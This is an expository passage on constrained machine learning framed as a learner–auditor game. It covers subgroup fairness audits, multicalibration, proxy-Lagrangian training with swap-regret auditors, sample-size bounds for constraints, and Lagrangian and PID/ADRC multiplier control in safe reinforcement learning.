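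Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment and added three datasets, again with fictitious play, linear models and C = 10. On Communities and Crime, the worst violation the auditor could find fell from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a subgroup with α = 10%, this corresponds to a gap falling from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Reducing the violation further raised the error rate even more. In the original experiment, eliminating all measured unfairness raised the error rate to about 0.21.

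The follow-up also tested whether the search was necessary. Kearns and colleagues trained other models with a version of the Agarwal algorithm that compared groups on one protected attribute at a time, then ran the subgroup auditor on those models.

| Dataset | Examples | Protected attributes | Did the subgroup game settle? | Was single-attribute training enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Mostly | No |
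| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Yes, within thousands of rounds | Nearly |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | No | No |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Less clearly | No |

Single-attribute training left considerably more subgroup unfairness than the subgroup game did on three of the four datasets. Law School was the exception, and its small number of protected attributes doesn't explain why, since Adult has even fewer. Reducing single-attribute gaps usually reduced subgroup gaps too, though by less than the subgroup game did. On Student, single-attribute and subgroup gaps showed no clear relationship.

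The violations in the single-attribute models are real, because the auditor's subgroups can be checked by counting. But the comparison favors the subgroup game, because only its models were trained against this auditor. If regression missed some subgroups, the subgroup models would look fairer than they are, and the true difference between the two methods would be smaller than measured.

On the Adult dataset, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The error rate was still oscillating, the measured violation was very noisy, and a looser fairness limit did not reliably give a lower error rate. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the imperfect searches caused this. They still found the runs useful for generating candidate classifiers, and kept each one that no other candidate beat on both error and measured unfairness. But this selection relies on the same auditor, so a classifier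 can be kept because the auditor missed the subgroup with the largest violation.

### An exhaustive check on two attributes

Kearns and colleagues tested the auditor directly in a separate run on Communities and Crime. They protected only two attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, which left few enough subgroups to check one by one. The regression-based auditor still set the penalties. In every round, a brute-force auditor also measured about 400 subgroups defined by linear thresholds on a coarse grid, but it had no influence on training.

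Before the game had any effect, the largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the subgroups had violations above 0.02. The classifier wrongly labeled mostly white communities as high-crime more often than mostly black ones. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the largest violation on the grid was under 0.0028.

This is the best evidence in the two papers that the learner satisfied the subgroup rule and didn't just benefit from a weak search. But it covers the easiest case, because a regression is unlikely to miss much with only two attributes. The grid could also have skipped a bad subgroup between its points. A grid of the same fineness over all 18 attributes would have more than 10²³ points, so the main experiment has no comparable check. Violations are also still weighted by subgroup size, so a value of 0.0028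 would allow a subgroup with α = 1% to have a false-positive rate 28 percentage points from the average.

### Little evidence on new data

All these results, including the brute-force audit, are in-sample. Kearns and colleagues trained and audited on the same examples, treating each dataset as the whole population, because they were studying whether the game converges. They left experiments on test data for future work.

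The theory from Kearns and colleagues does cover new data, but it requires far more examples than they had. The sampling error in a subgroup's violation is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples and d is the combined VC dimension of the learner's models and the auditor's subgroups. With linear thresholds over 122 features for the learner and 18 for the auditor, d is about 140. For 1,994 communities, the formula gives an error of about 0.27, ten times the violation at the start of the game. Kearns and colleagues expect results on new data to be much better than this worst case. That is plausible, but neither paper measures results on new data.

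The evidence is better for short lists of groups. Agarwal and colleagues held back a quarter of each of their four datasets for testing. On this held-out data, their method generally matched or beat three alternatives in the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their models were also simple relative to the size of the datasets, which had about 8,000 to 60,000 examples each.

A larger model's fairness violation can be much higher on test data than on training data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with a constraint of equalized odds between men and women. They used a simpler method from the Agarwal paper, which trains one model for each of a fixed set of multipliers and keeps the best. With a fairness tolerance of 1%, the violation was 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. For logistic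 regression on income data, using the full game instead of the fixed set, the violation was 6.8% on the training data and 6.7% on the test data.

Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to rare combinations of group and label. A flexible network can fit its few training examples of blond men almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. They therefore train the network to classify examples from rare combinations by a wider margin. This cut the test violation from 20.3% to 2.8%, but they chose the settings for both methods using test results, and their own method had more settings to tune.

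These experiments use two groups chosen in advance. An auditor that searches a large family of subgroups has more chances to find a pattern that exists only in the training data. Weighting subgroups by size offers some protection because it keeps very small ones from dominating the measurement, but it does so by tolerating large gaps in them.

Both algorithms are now in common software. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the documentation of several fairness toolkits, including AIF360, which offers the subgroup method under the name GerryFair. They found no description of GerryFair's overall approach and no direct statement of its fairness guarantee, though an expert could work out the guarantee from the example notebooks. A developer who relies on the toolkit could easily miss how much the guarantee depends on C and on the auditor's search.

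### The same game with a calibration rule

False-positive rates suit a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. For a model that outputs probabilities, the corresponding rule is multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated both overall and within every subgroup, such as women.

Haghtalab and colleagues write this as a game with the same structure. The auditor names a subgroup S, a narrow range of predictions v and a direction, too high or too low. For yes-or-no outcomes, the rule is

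| E[(h(x) − y) · 1{h(x) in v and x in S}] | ≤ ε for every S and v

where h(x) is the predicted probability, y is the outcome (0 or 1), and the indicator 1{…} restricts the average to members of S whose predictions fall in v. If the auditor reports that predictions near 70% are too high for women, the learner lowers them for those women, and the auditor searches again.

The learner has an easier task here than in the false-positive game. A model that gave everyone their true probability would satisfy every limit exactly, so the limits don't force a trade-off with accuracy. The learner also runs a separate low-regret rule for each possible input and adjusts only the predictions the auditor has criticized, so it doesn't have to train a new model each round. Its total regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln k) for k possible outcomes, however many subgroups there are. For yes-or-no outcomes and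 ε = 0.01, the constants in the proof give about 1.8 million rounds.

With a best-responding auditor, the developer can deploy a single predictor instead of a mixture. If the auditor can also detect when no violation above ε remains, the game can stop and return the current predictor. Both results assume a reliable search for the worst subgroup, which is again an agnostic learning problem. A heuristic auditor that misses a badly calibrated subgroup would end the game too early.

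Small subgroups are a weak point in this game too. The rule averages errors over the whole population, so at ε = 0.01, predictions for a subgroup that makes up 1% of people could be wrong by any amount. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a stricter limit of ε√P(S) is achievable, where P(S) is the subgroup's share of the population. For the 1% subgroup, this limits the average error to 10 percentage points if all its predictions fall in one range. The number of examples needed for the stricter limit grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε³ for their standard single-predictor method. An equally strict limit for every subgroup, whatever its size, requires the developer to sample from each one directly.

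The standard guarantee also assumes that the model's predictions can depend on subgroup membership. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that this is often impractical when the subgroups are protected demographics. If the model's inputs don't include subgroup membership, and two subgroups with the same input features have different outcomes, there may be no predictor calibrated for both.

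## When the measured constraint differs from the intended one

In the subgroup game, the learner responded to each new set of penalties by solving a weighted classification problem. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A rule that counts decisions gives gradient descent no direction to follow, so developers replace it with a smooth formula, and a model can satisfy the formula while breaking the rule. Even when the auditor measures the rule itself, it measures violations on training data, while the rule is meant for future cases. In the four-gap accounting, the difference between the formula and the rule adds to V₄ − V₃, and the difference between training data and future cases adds to V₂ − V₁.

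### Why counts give no gradient

One version of the 80% rule used in some US laws requires each group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the overall rate. Suppose a lender's model accepts everyone with a score above zero. A tiny change to one parameter moves every score slightly but almost never moves one across zero, so the acceptance rates stay the same. The gradient of the violation is therefore zero almost everywhere, however heavily the auditor penalizes the violation.

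A common fix is to replace each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to a larger group, in which half score 3 and half score −3, while everyone in the smaller group scores −0.1. The lender rejects the whole smaller group. But the sigmoid of −0.1 is 0.475, so the smooth version gives that group an acceptance rate of 47.5%, against 49.5% overall. If both players use the sigmoid, the auditor finds no violation and imposes no penalty.

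A hinge errs in the other direction. It replaces each acceptance with max(0, 1 + s) and each rejection with max(0, 1 − s), where s is the score. These values are never smaller than the counts they replace, so any model that satisfies the hinge version also satisfies the rule, but many good models fail the hinge version. For example, a lender that accepts half of each group, with a score of 1 for accepted applicants and −1 for rejected ones, meets the 80% rule with 10 percentage points to spare. The hinge version counts each acceptance twice in the overall rate and each rejection twice in the group's rate, so the group's acceptance rate comes out as 0% against a threshold of 80%.

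### A substitute for the learner only

Only the learner needs a gradient. The auditor just has to measure the violation, which it can do by counting. In the proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter and colleagues, the learner therefore trains on a smooth substitute, or proxy, while the auditor sets penalties using the original rule. The auditor divides a total weight of 1 between the task (w₀) and the m limits (w₁ to wₘ), and the two players have different objectives:

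learner minimises w₀f(θ) + w₁g̃₁(θ) + … + wₘg̃ₘ(θ)

auditor maximises w₁g₁(θ) + … + wₘgₘ(θ)

Here gᵢ is the true violation of limit i, and g̃ᵢ is a smooth upper bound on it. The auditor moves weight from the task to a limit when the model breaks that limit, and does best to put all the weight on the task when every limit has slack.

This game is not zero-sum. For the lender that accepts half of each group, the true violation is −0.1 and the hinge violation is 0.8. Any weight on the limit raises the learner's loss and lowers the auditor's payoff, so the auditor removes the weight and the learner can go back to improving accuracy.

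The approach works only if someone can evaluate the original rule during training. Acceptances are easy to count, but harm in a chatbot's answers can't be counted the same way, so developers usually measure it with a learned cost model, which is itself a substitute for the original rule.

### Why the auditor needs low swap regret

The earlier equilibrium proof combined the two players' regrets by cancelling the average payoff they shared, which doesn't work when their payoffs differ. Computing the kind of equilibrium used so far is also much harder in games that are not zero-sum, and nobody knows an efficient general method. Cotter and colleagues instead use a weaker equilibrium and hold the auditor to a stricter standard.

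Ordinary regret compares a player's record with a single fixed move. Swap regret compares it with the best rule of the form "whenever you chose i, choose s(i) instead". For the auditor it is

max over s of the average of Σᵢ wᵢ · (g at s(i) − gᵢ)

with g₀ = 0 for weight on the task. An invented record with two limits shows the difference:

| Rounds | Auditor's weight | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
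| Odd | All on the task | Broken by 0.1 | Met with 0.1 to spare |
| Even | All on limit 2 | Met with 0.1 to spare | Broken by 0.1 |

The auditor's average payoff is 0.05, and any fixed choice would have earned 0, so it has no ordinary regret. But in every odd round it ignored a violation of limit 1. Moving its weight from the task to limit 1 in those rounds would have gained 0.05 on average, which is its swap regret.

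This particular swap is what proves that the final model nearly meets the limits. The final model is a mixture that draws each round's model with probability proportional to w₀ in that round, which favors rounds when the auditor found little to penalize. Moving the task's weight to limit i would have gained the auditor the average of w₀gᵢ, and this can't exceed its swap regret ε. Dividing by w̄₀, the average weight on the task, gives

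expected violation of limit i ≤ ε / w̄₀

In the table, this is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the violation in the odd rounds. The bound applies to the original rule and does not involve the proxy. With only one limit, ordinary regret would be enough, because always choosing that limit would gain exactly as much as this swap.

The learner needs only low ordinary regret. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) call the result a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium in a longer companion paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. In this equilibrium, the learner can gain little by switching to any fixed model, and the auditor can gain little from any swap.

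The guarantee still depends on w̄₀ staying well above zero. Suppose the loss has range B, the learner's regret is ε′, and some model meets every proxy limit with margin γ. Then w̄₀ is at least (γ − ε − ε′) / (γ + B). With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = ε′ = 0.001, the violation is at most about 0.011. For four limits, the auditor's algorithm needs about 32 million rounds to reach this bound. The margin is measured on the proxy, so a proxy as strict as the hinge may leave very little margin.

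The accuracy guarantee is weaker. The mixture is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best model that satisfies the proxies, and this guarantee is no better than the one that holds when both players use the hinge. Any further gain in accuracy has to be shown by experiment.

### What the experiments found

The census experiment of Cotter and colleagues, with its 95% limit for the high earners in each group, compared the two approaches. These are the results on test data, with three-model mixtures in the last two rows:

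| Training | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for the learner only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

When both players used the hinge loss, training overshot the target for women and black people and lost accuracy. Training with the proxy-Lagrangian ended close to the 95% target and matched the unconstrained model's error rate.

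The companion paper's results on seven datasets are more mixed. One Google task was to decide whether a search query calls for a map, and the new model had to be at least as accurate as the old one in each of ten regions. With the hinge for both players, the worst training violation was 1.8 percentage points, against 1.9 with no limits. The proxy-Lagrangian met all ten limits on the training data and lowered the training error from 30.9% to 29.5%. On a bank marketing dataset, the last model from hinge training gave every customer the same answer, which makes the rates equal across groups but the model useless.

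An overly strict proxy can help on new data. For a task that matched business listings, both methods met every limit in training. On test data, using the hinge for both players gave a worst violation of 2.8 points and an error rate of 25.4%, while the proxy-Lagrangian gave a worst violation of 9.0 points and an error rate of 19.8%. The hinge's excess strictness had acted as a safety margin. Cotter and colleagues conclude that the seven experiments don't settle which method gives better models in practice.

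The researchers also tried an auditor with low ordinary regret, which is simpler to implement. Compared with the swap-regret version, it usually gave slightly smaller violations on test data and slightly higher error. The swap-regret version was clearly better only on the map task, and the researchers found no experimental evidence to justify its extra complexity.

Even when an auditor applies a rule exactly, the result depends on how the developer wrote the rule. Suppose no group's false-positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate. At an overall rate of 8%, the cap is 10%. If the learner raises the overall rate to 20% by producing more false positives in every group, the cap rises to 25% and the permitted gap grows from 2 percentage points to 5. Cotter and colleagues warn that such a rule can reward the learner for making more errors, and they generally prefer a fixed allowance in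 percentage points.

### Separate data for the auditor

A model can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it on new data, even when its accuracy holds up. In the celebrity photograph experiments of Deng and colleagues, the gap between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. Small groups are again part of the cause. The companion paper's version of the census experiment had only 345 high-earning black people in its training set. The proxy-Lagrangian mixture's worst violation in that experiment was 1.8 points in training and 5.6 points on test data, the same as the unconstrained model.

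One remedy is to choose the constraint penalties, like any other training setting, on data the learner has not used. In their paper on well-generalizing classifiers, Cotter and colleagues give the learner one dataset and the auditor another. Because the players again have different objectives, they reuse the proxy-Lagrangian and its swap-regret auditor.

Their proof limits how many models the auditor's data can choose between. They round the auditor's weights to a finite grid. For each grid point, the learner's search returns one fixed model, which depends only on the learner's data. The auditor's data can then select among these candidates but can't shape them. With n examples for the auditor, m limits and failure probability δ, the difference between violations on the auditor's data and on new data is at most

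r · √((m · ln(10b/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n)

where r is the range of each limit's formula, b bounds the size of the losses and ε is the target for the auditor's regret. The size of the network doesn't appear. With four limits, r = b = 1, ε = 0.01, 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.04. It is much looser for a small group, because the limit's formula divides by the group's share of the data, which increases r.

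The two datasets must be independent samples from the same population, and the learner's search must come close to the best model every time. A second version uses gradient descent but requires strongly convex losses. The bound also covers only generalization from the auditor's data to new data. To show that the violation on the auditor's data is small, the theorem requires the sampling errors on both datasets to fit within the margin γ, and the learner's sampling error does depend on the size of the network.

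The experiments used simpler algorithms without these guarantees, and averaged 100 runs. Each cell gives the test error and then the worst violation in percentage points, with negative numbers for slack:

| Dataset | No limits | Shared data | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, −0.8 |
| Business listings | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |
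| Adult, under the 80% rule | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |

Giving the learner and auditor separate data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets, but the error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points because the learner had only half the examples. The benefit was clearest on COMPAS, where ordinary constrained training had barely helped. On Adult, shared data had already removed most of the violation without raising test error. Cotter and colleagues used larger networks than Adult and COMPAS needed so that the models would overfit. In a 2023 comparison, *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints* found much smaller gains from splitting the data. The companion paper suggests a simpler approach, training against a slightly stricter limit than the intended one, but the four-dataset experiment did not test it.

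### How many examples a limit needs

In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) study how much data a learner needs to satisfy limits on new cases. In the standard definition, a class of models is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, with enough examples, a learner can find a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their constrained version, PACC, adds that the model may exceed each average limit by at most ε. A limit that applies to every individual may fail for at most a share ε of the population.

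They prove that, for bounded losses, every PAC learnable class is also PACC learnable, and that the number of examples has the same form:

N = K · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension and K is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. In this sense, adding limits doesn't make learning harder. But the learner needs N examples from every distribution that a limit refers to. If a limit concerns high-earning black people, it needs N of them. A linear model on the census data has d = 123. Even with K = 1, 345 examples guarantee a violation no smaller than about 0.6 at 95% confidence, which is too loose to be useful.

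This theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best model that meets every limit on the training data, which is impractical for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a second result for the Lagrangian method. It requires losses that are convex in the model's outputs, a network that can imitate any function in a broader convex class to within ν, and a model that meets the limits with room to spare. The result can then fall short of the best loss by an extra

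(1 + sum of the optimal prices) · M · ν

where M measures how quickly the losses change with the outputs. More data does not shrink this term, although a more flexible network can. Counts are not convex, so the second theorem covers a hinge version of the 80% rule but not the rule itself.

In Chamon and Ribeiro's census experiment, a small network changed about 8% of its test predictions when they reversed each person's gender. After they trained it with a limit on this change for each individual, reversing gender left more than 99% of predictions the same. They acknowledge that hiding gender from the model could achieve this too, but the constrained training also produced a Lagrange multiplier for each person's limit. The fifth of people with the largest multipliers were more often non-white, born outside the US or married, which suggests that other features correlated with gender made the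 limit harder to meet.

### Later work without convexity

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses the PACC definition for limits at individual data points. Rahimi and colleagues drop the convexity assumptions. They argue that smooth convex losses are well justified as substitutes for prediction error, but that no general theory shows they preserve limits on recall, false positives or equalized odds. They study a family of models instead of a fixed network. The models' allowed complexity grows with the data, but slowly enough to control sampling error.

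With enough data, this method gets as close as desired to the optimal loss, but some constraint violation may remain. The amount depends on the problem, and it is zero if the best achievable Lagrangian changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier around the optimum. The two-policy example doesn't meet this condition because the learner's best score has a kink at the optimal multiplier, 1.5. Below 1.5, the score falls by 3 per unit increase in the multiplier, because policy A exceeds the constraint's limit by 3. Above 1.5, it rises by 1 per unit, because policy B is under the limit by 1.

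Rahimi and colleagues also prove that for such flexible models, no single sample size is enough for every population. They argue that earlier guarantees also depend on the population, through the margin γ, which a developer cannot determine from the model or the loss. Their own result needs a further assumption about how the trained models behave as data accumulates. Non-convex problems can also be handled with the augmented Lagrangian, which Boero and colleagues studied in 2025, but Rahimi and colleagues object that developers must tune its penalty along with the Lagrange multipliers, which can make training unstable.

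All of these bounds assume that new cases come from the same distributions as the training data. Chamon and Ribeiro ran an experiment that went beyond that assumption. Their image classifier was 93.5% accurate on pictures of clothing but misclassified every one after small adversarial changes to the pixels. They then trained it under a limit on its loss against a quick five-step attack and tested it against a stronger attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. As they allowed larger changes in training, the classifier became more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The theorem covers new images altered by the five-step attack, so only the test provides evidence of robustness to the stronger one.

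## Safe reinforcement learning with a price on violations

The sampling bounds for classifiers assume that the learner cannot influence which cases it meets, but a reinforcement learner can. A robot that turns left sees whatever is on the left, so changing its policy also changes its data. The auditor only raises or lowers a multiplier on a cost that someone else has defined. If that cost counts collisions but not near misses, no multiplier can penalize near misses.

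### Rewards, costs and a limit

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step t, an agent in state sₜ takes an action aₜ, receives a reward r and incurs a cost c. It then moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on sₜ and aₜ. A policy π sets the probability of each action in each state. Its expected totals are

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]

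where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The learner must maximise J(π) while keeping J_C(π) at or below a limit d.

Most methods use a primal-dual loop, which alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier λ (the dual variable):

1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the total cost J_C. For each action, also estimate how much more reward and cost it leads to than the policy's average. These estimates are the action's advantages, A_R and A_C.
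3. Update the policy to favor actions with a high A_R − λA_C.
4. Update the multiplier as before, in proportion to the measured excess, J_C − d.

The code example in *Lagrangian Methods*, in the SafePO library's documentation, sets the limit at 25, starts the multiplier λ at 0.001 and gives it a learning rate of 0.035. It also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce an equally large change in the policy.

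### Why there is no duality gap

For any multiplier, the learner's best Lagrangian score is at least as high as the best reward within the limit. The auditor looks for the multiplier that minimizes this score, and the duality gap is the remaining difference. In the two-policy example, the gap was 1.5 without mixtures (5.5 against 4) and zero with them.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a CMDP has no duality gap if its policies can randomise their actions freely. This is surprising because the problem is not convex. For example, suppose an agent moves left or right twice and earns 1 if the two moves match. Always going left earns 1, and so does always going right. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a coin flip at each move, which earns only ½ on average.

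The proof averages something else: how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. These discounted frequencies, called the occupation measure, are

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

In the example, half of the averaged visits go left twice and the other half go right twice. The policy that produces these visits flips a coin for its first move and then repeats that move, so it earns 1. In general, the average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in ρ, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, possibly with infinitely many variables. Averaging two occupation measures also averages their rewards and costs, so a single policy can match the expected reward and cost of any mixture. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits. If rewards are also bounded and some policy meets every limit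 with some margin, the duality gap is zero.

A neural network can represent only some policies. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total of ε in every state, the auditor's best value falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖ · B) · ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the costs at each step, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tighter problem. With both bounds at 1, multipliers that sum to 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 3, out of a largest possible return of 100. Longer horizons loosen the bound because small errors in the policy have more time to add up.

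Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks don't satisfy this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time without sometimes steering into it. The convergence proof also requires the learner to come close to the best policy for each multiplier, the same assumption about the optimiser that weakened the theorem for classifiers.

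A small experiment shows the effects of both approximations. An agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the best route for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Forcing the policy to treat neighboring squares alike widened the gap, and at the coarsest setting the agent never learned a successful policy.

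### The right price may not identify the right policy

Zero duality gap means the auditor can find the optimal value, but even with the right multiplier, the learner may not know which policy to choose. This problem arises in the two-policy game and also in the two-region task from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. In the smallest version of that task, an agent in state R₀ must move to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the remaining time as possible in R₀. The best policy flips a coin at every step, which splits the agent's time equally among the three states.

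Each step in R₀ earns 1, and the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ act as rewards for time in the other two states. The learner's best responses are as follows:

| Multipliers | Best response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ whenever possible | Half the time in R₀, too little left for R₁ and R₂ |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | No time in R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | No time in R₁ |
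| Both equal to 1 | Any policy | Every policy scores the same |

At the optimal multipliers, both equal to 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ = ⅓, which is the best achievable time in R₀. So there is no duality gap, but the multipliers don't determine how to act. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common, because a problem with limits often needs random actions, while a problem with fixed weights always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

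To address this, they make the multipliers part of the agent's input. During training, the policy learns a best response to each of many values of λ. After deployment, the agent keeps measuring its performance and updating λ, which tracks how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. In the three-state task, when the agent has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises above 1 and the policy switches to staying there. This switching meets the requirements even though no single setting of the policy does. In a larger test, an agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

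The theorem covers the long-run average of a trajectory, so the agent can break a limit for a while and make up for it later. The theorem also requires someone to measure whatever the limit restricts for as long as the agent operates. That is easy for a region on a map, but an injury is hard to measure soon enough to be useful.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the multiplier after deployment, in a model that learns from its recent episodes without changing its weights. The method caps the multiplier at the largest tested value that kept the average return above 75% of the return with no penalty. These caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. A cap chosen to protect the return could be too low to enforce a limit, but on the training tasks the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its cap.

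### Why the multiplier overshoots

The ordinary primal-dual loop doesn't have a best response ready for each multiplier, so the policy must relearn every time the multiplier changes. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the loop on the three-state task, λ₁ passed 1 at about iteration 382,000 and kept climbing, but the policy didn't switch until about iteration 390,000.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the problem to the update rule. The rule sets the multiplier to a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit, so it peaks just when the penalty should be easing off.

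Suppose the cost holds steady when the multiplier is 2, and each unit above 2 lowers the cost by 10 per round. The ordinary rule adds a tenth of the current excess to the multiplier. The modified rule also adds a temporary amount, a twentieth of the current excess, which it recalculates each round.

| Round | Excess cost, ordinary rule | Multiplier | Excess cost, modified rule | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
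| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.0 | −5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | −10 | 2.0 | −7.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −10 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.1 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost is exactly at the limit in round 2, but the multiplier is at its highest and pushes the cost far below it. The cycle then repeats forever. The temporary term responds to the current violation, so the swings die out.

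### PID control

The temporary term is the P in PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. If gₜ is the excess J_C − d in round t, the full rule is

λₜ = max(0, K_P · gₜ + K_I · (g₁ + … + gₜ) + K_D · (gₜ − gₜ₋₁))

The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing quickly, even if the cost is still below the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that this term can cause instability. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, the ordinary rule made the cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within its limit. Stooke and colleagues also reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots pursue goals and incur a cost for touching hazards.

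Later comparisons are less favorable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary rule, even after considerable tuning. PID control also has three coefficients to set, while the ordinary rule has one step size and is already hard to tune. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward and a small one to violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced the trade-off between return and cost on eight tasks and found it highly sensitive to the multiplier. With a moving multiplier, developers therefore don't have to search for the right penalty weight, but they often have to search for the right update settings instead.

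A bad setting can destabilise the learner's training as well as the enforcement of the limit. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, two Lagrangian baselines started with a multiplier of 5. Violations increased the multiplier, the larger multiplier scaled up the policy's gradients, and training oscillated. The study used a single random seed, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often the problem occurs.

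### Two replacements from 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which adds a moving target and an observer to PID. The target starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the real limit. If the cost starts steady at 60 and the limit is 25, then at one of the speeds tested in the paper, the target is about 39 after 20 units of time and 26 after 50. The observer keeps a running estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier, including noise and changes in the policy. The controller corrects for this estimate directly, without waiting for violations to build up. With suitable settings, the formula reduces to the ordinary rule or to PID.

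They tested the three rules with four standard learning algorithms on two driving tasks. The table gives the share of training in which the policy exceeded its limit:

| Algorithm | CarPush: ordinary | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
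| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all eight comparisons, but on RacecarGoal it barely helped DDPG and TD3. Some results varied widely between runs. PPO's rate on RacecarGoal was 47% ± 22 with ADRC and 72% ± 25 with PID. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive a safe minimum for the observer's speed, which they say removes trial and error. However, the method is still sensitive to tuning. Changing another coefficient from 0.01 to 1 raised PPO's violation rate from 20% to 70%, though that was still below PID's 79% in the same experiment. The stability analysis applies to a simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier, not to the training of a neural network.

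Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the ordinary update in place and change how strongly the learner responds to it. When the cost exceeds the limit by g, the learner uses an effective multiplier of

λ + α · g / ‖∇g‖²

where ‖∇g‖ measures how quickly the cost changes as the policy's parameters change, and α sets the strength of the correction. To a first approximation, the distance back to the limit is g / ‖∇g‖. For an excess of 10, that is 5 units of parameter change where the slope is 2, but only 1 unit where the slope is 10. The formula therefore adds a strong push where the cost responds slowly and a gentle one where it responds fast. Below the limit, the extra term is zero, so it doesn't change which policies count as solutions.

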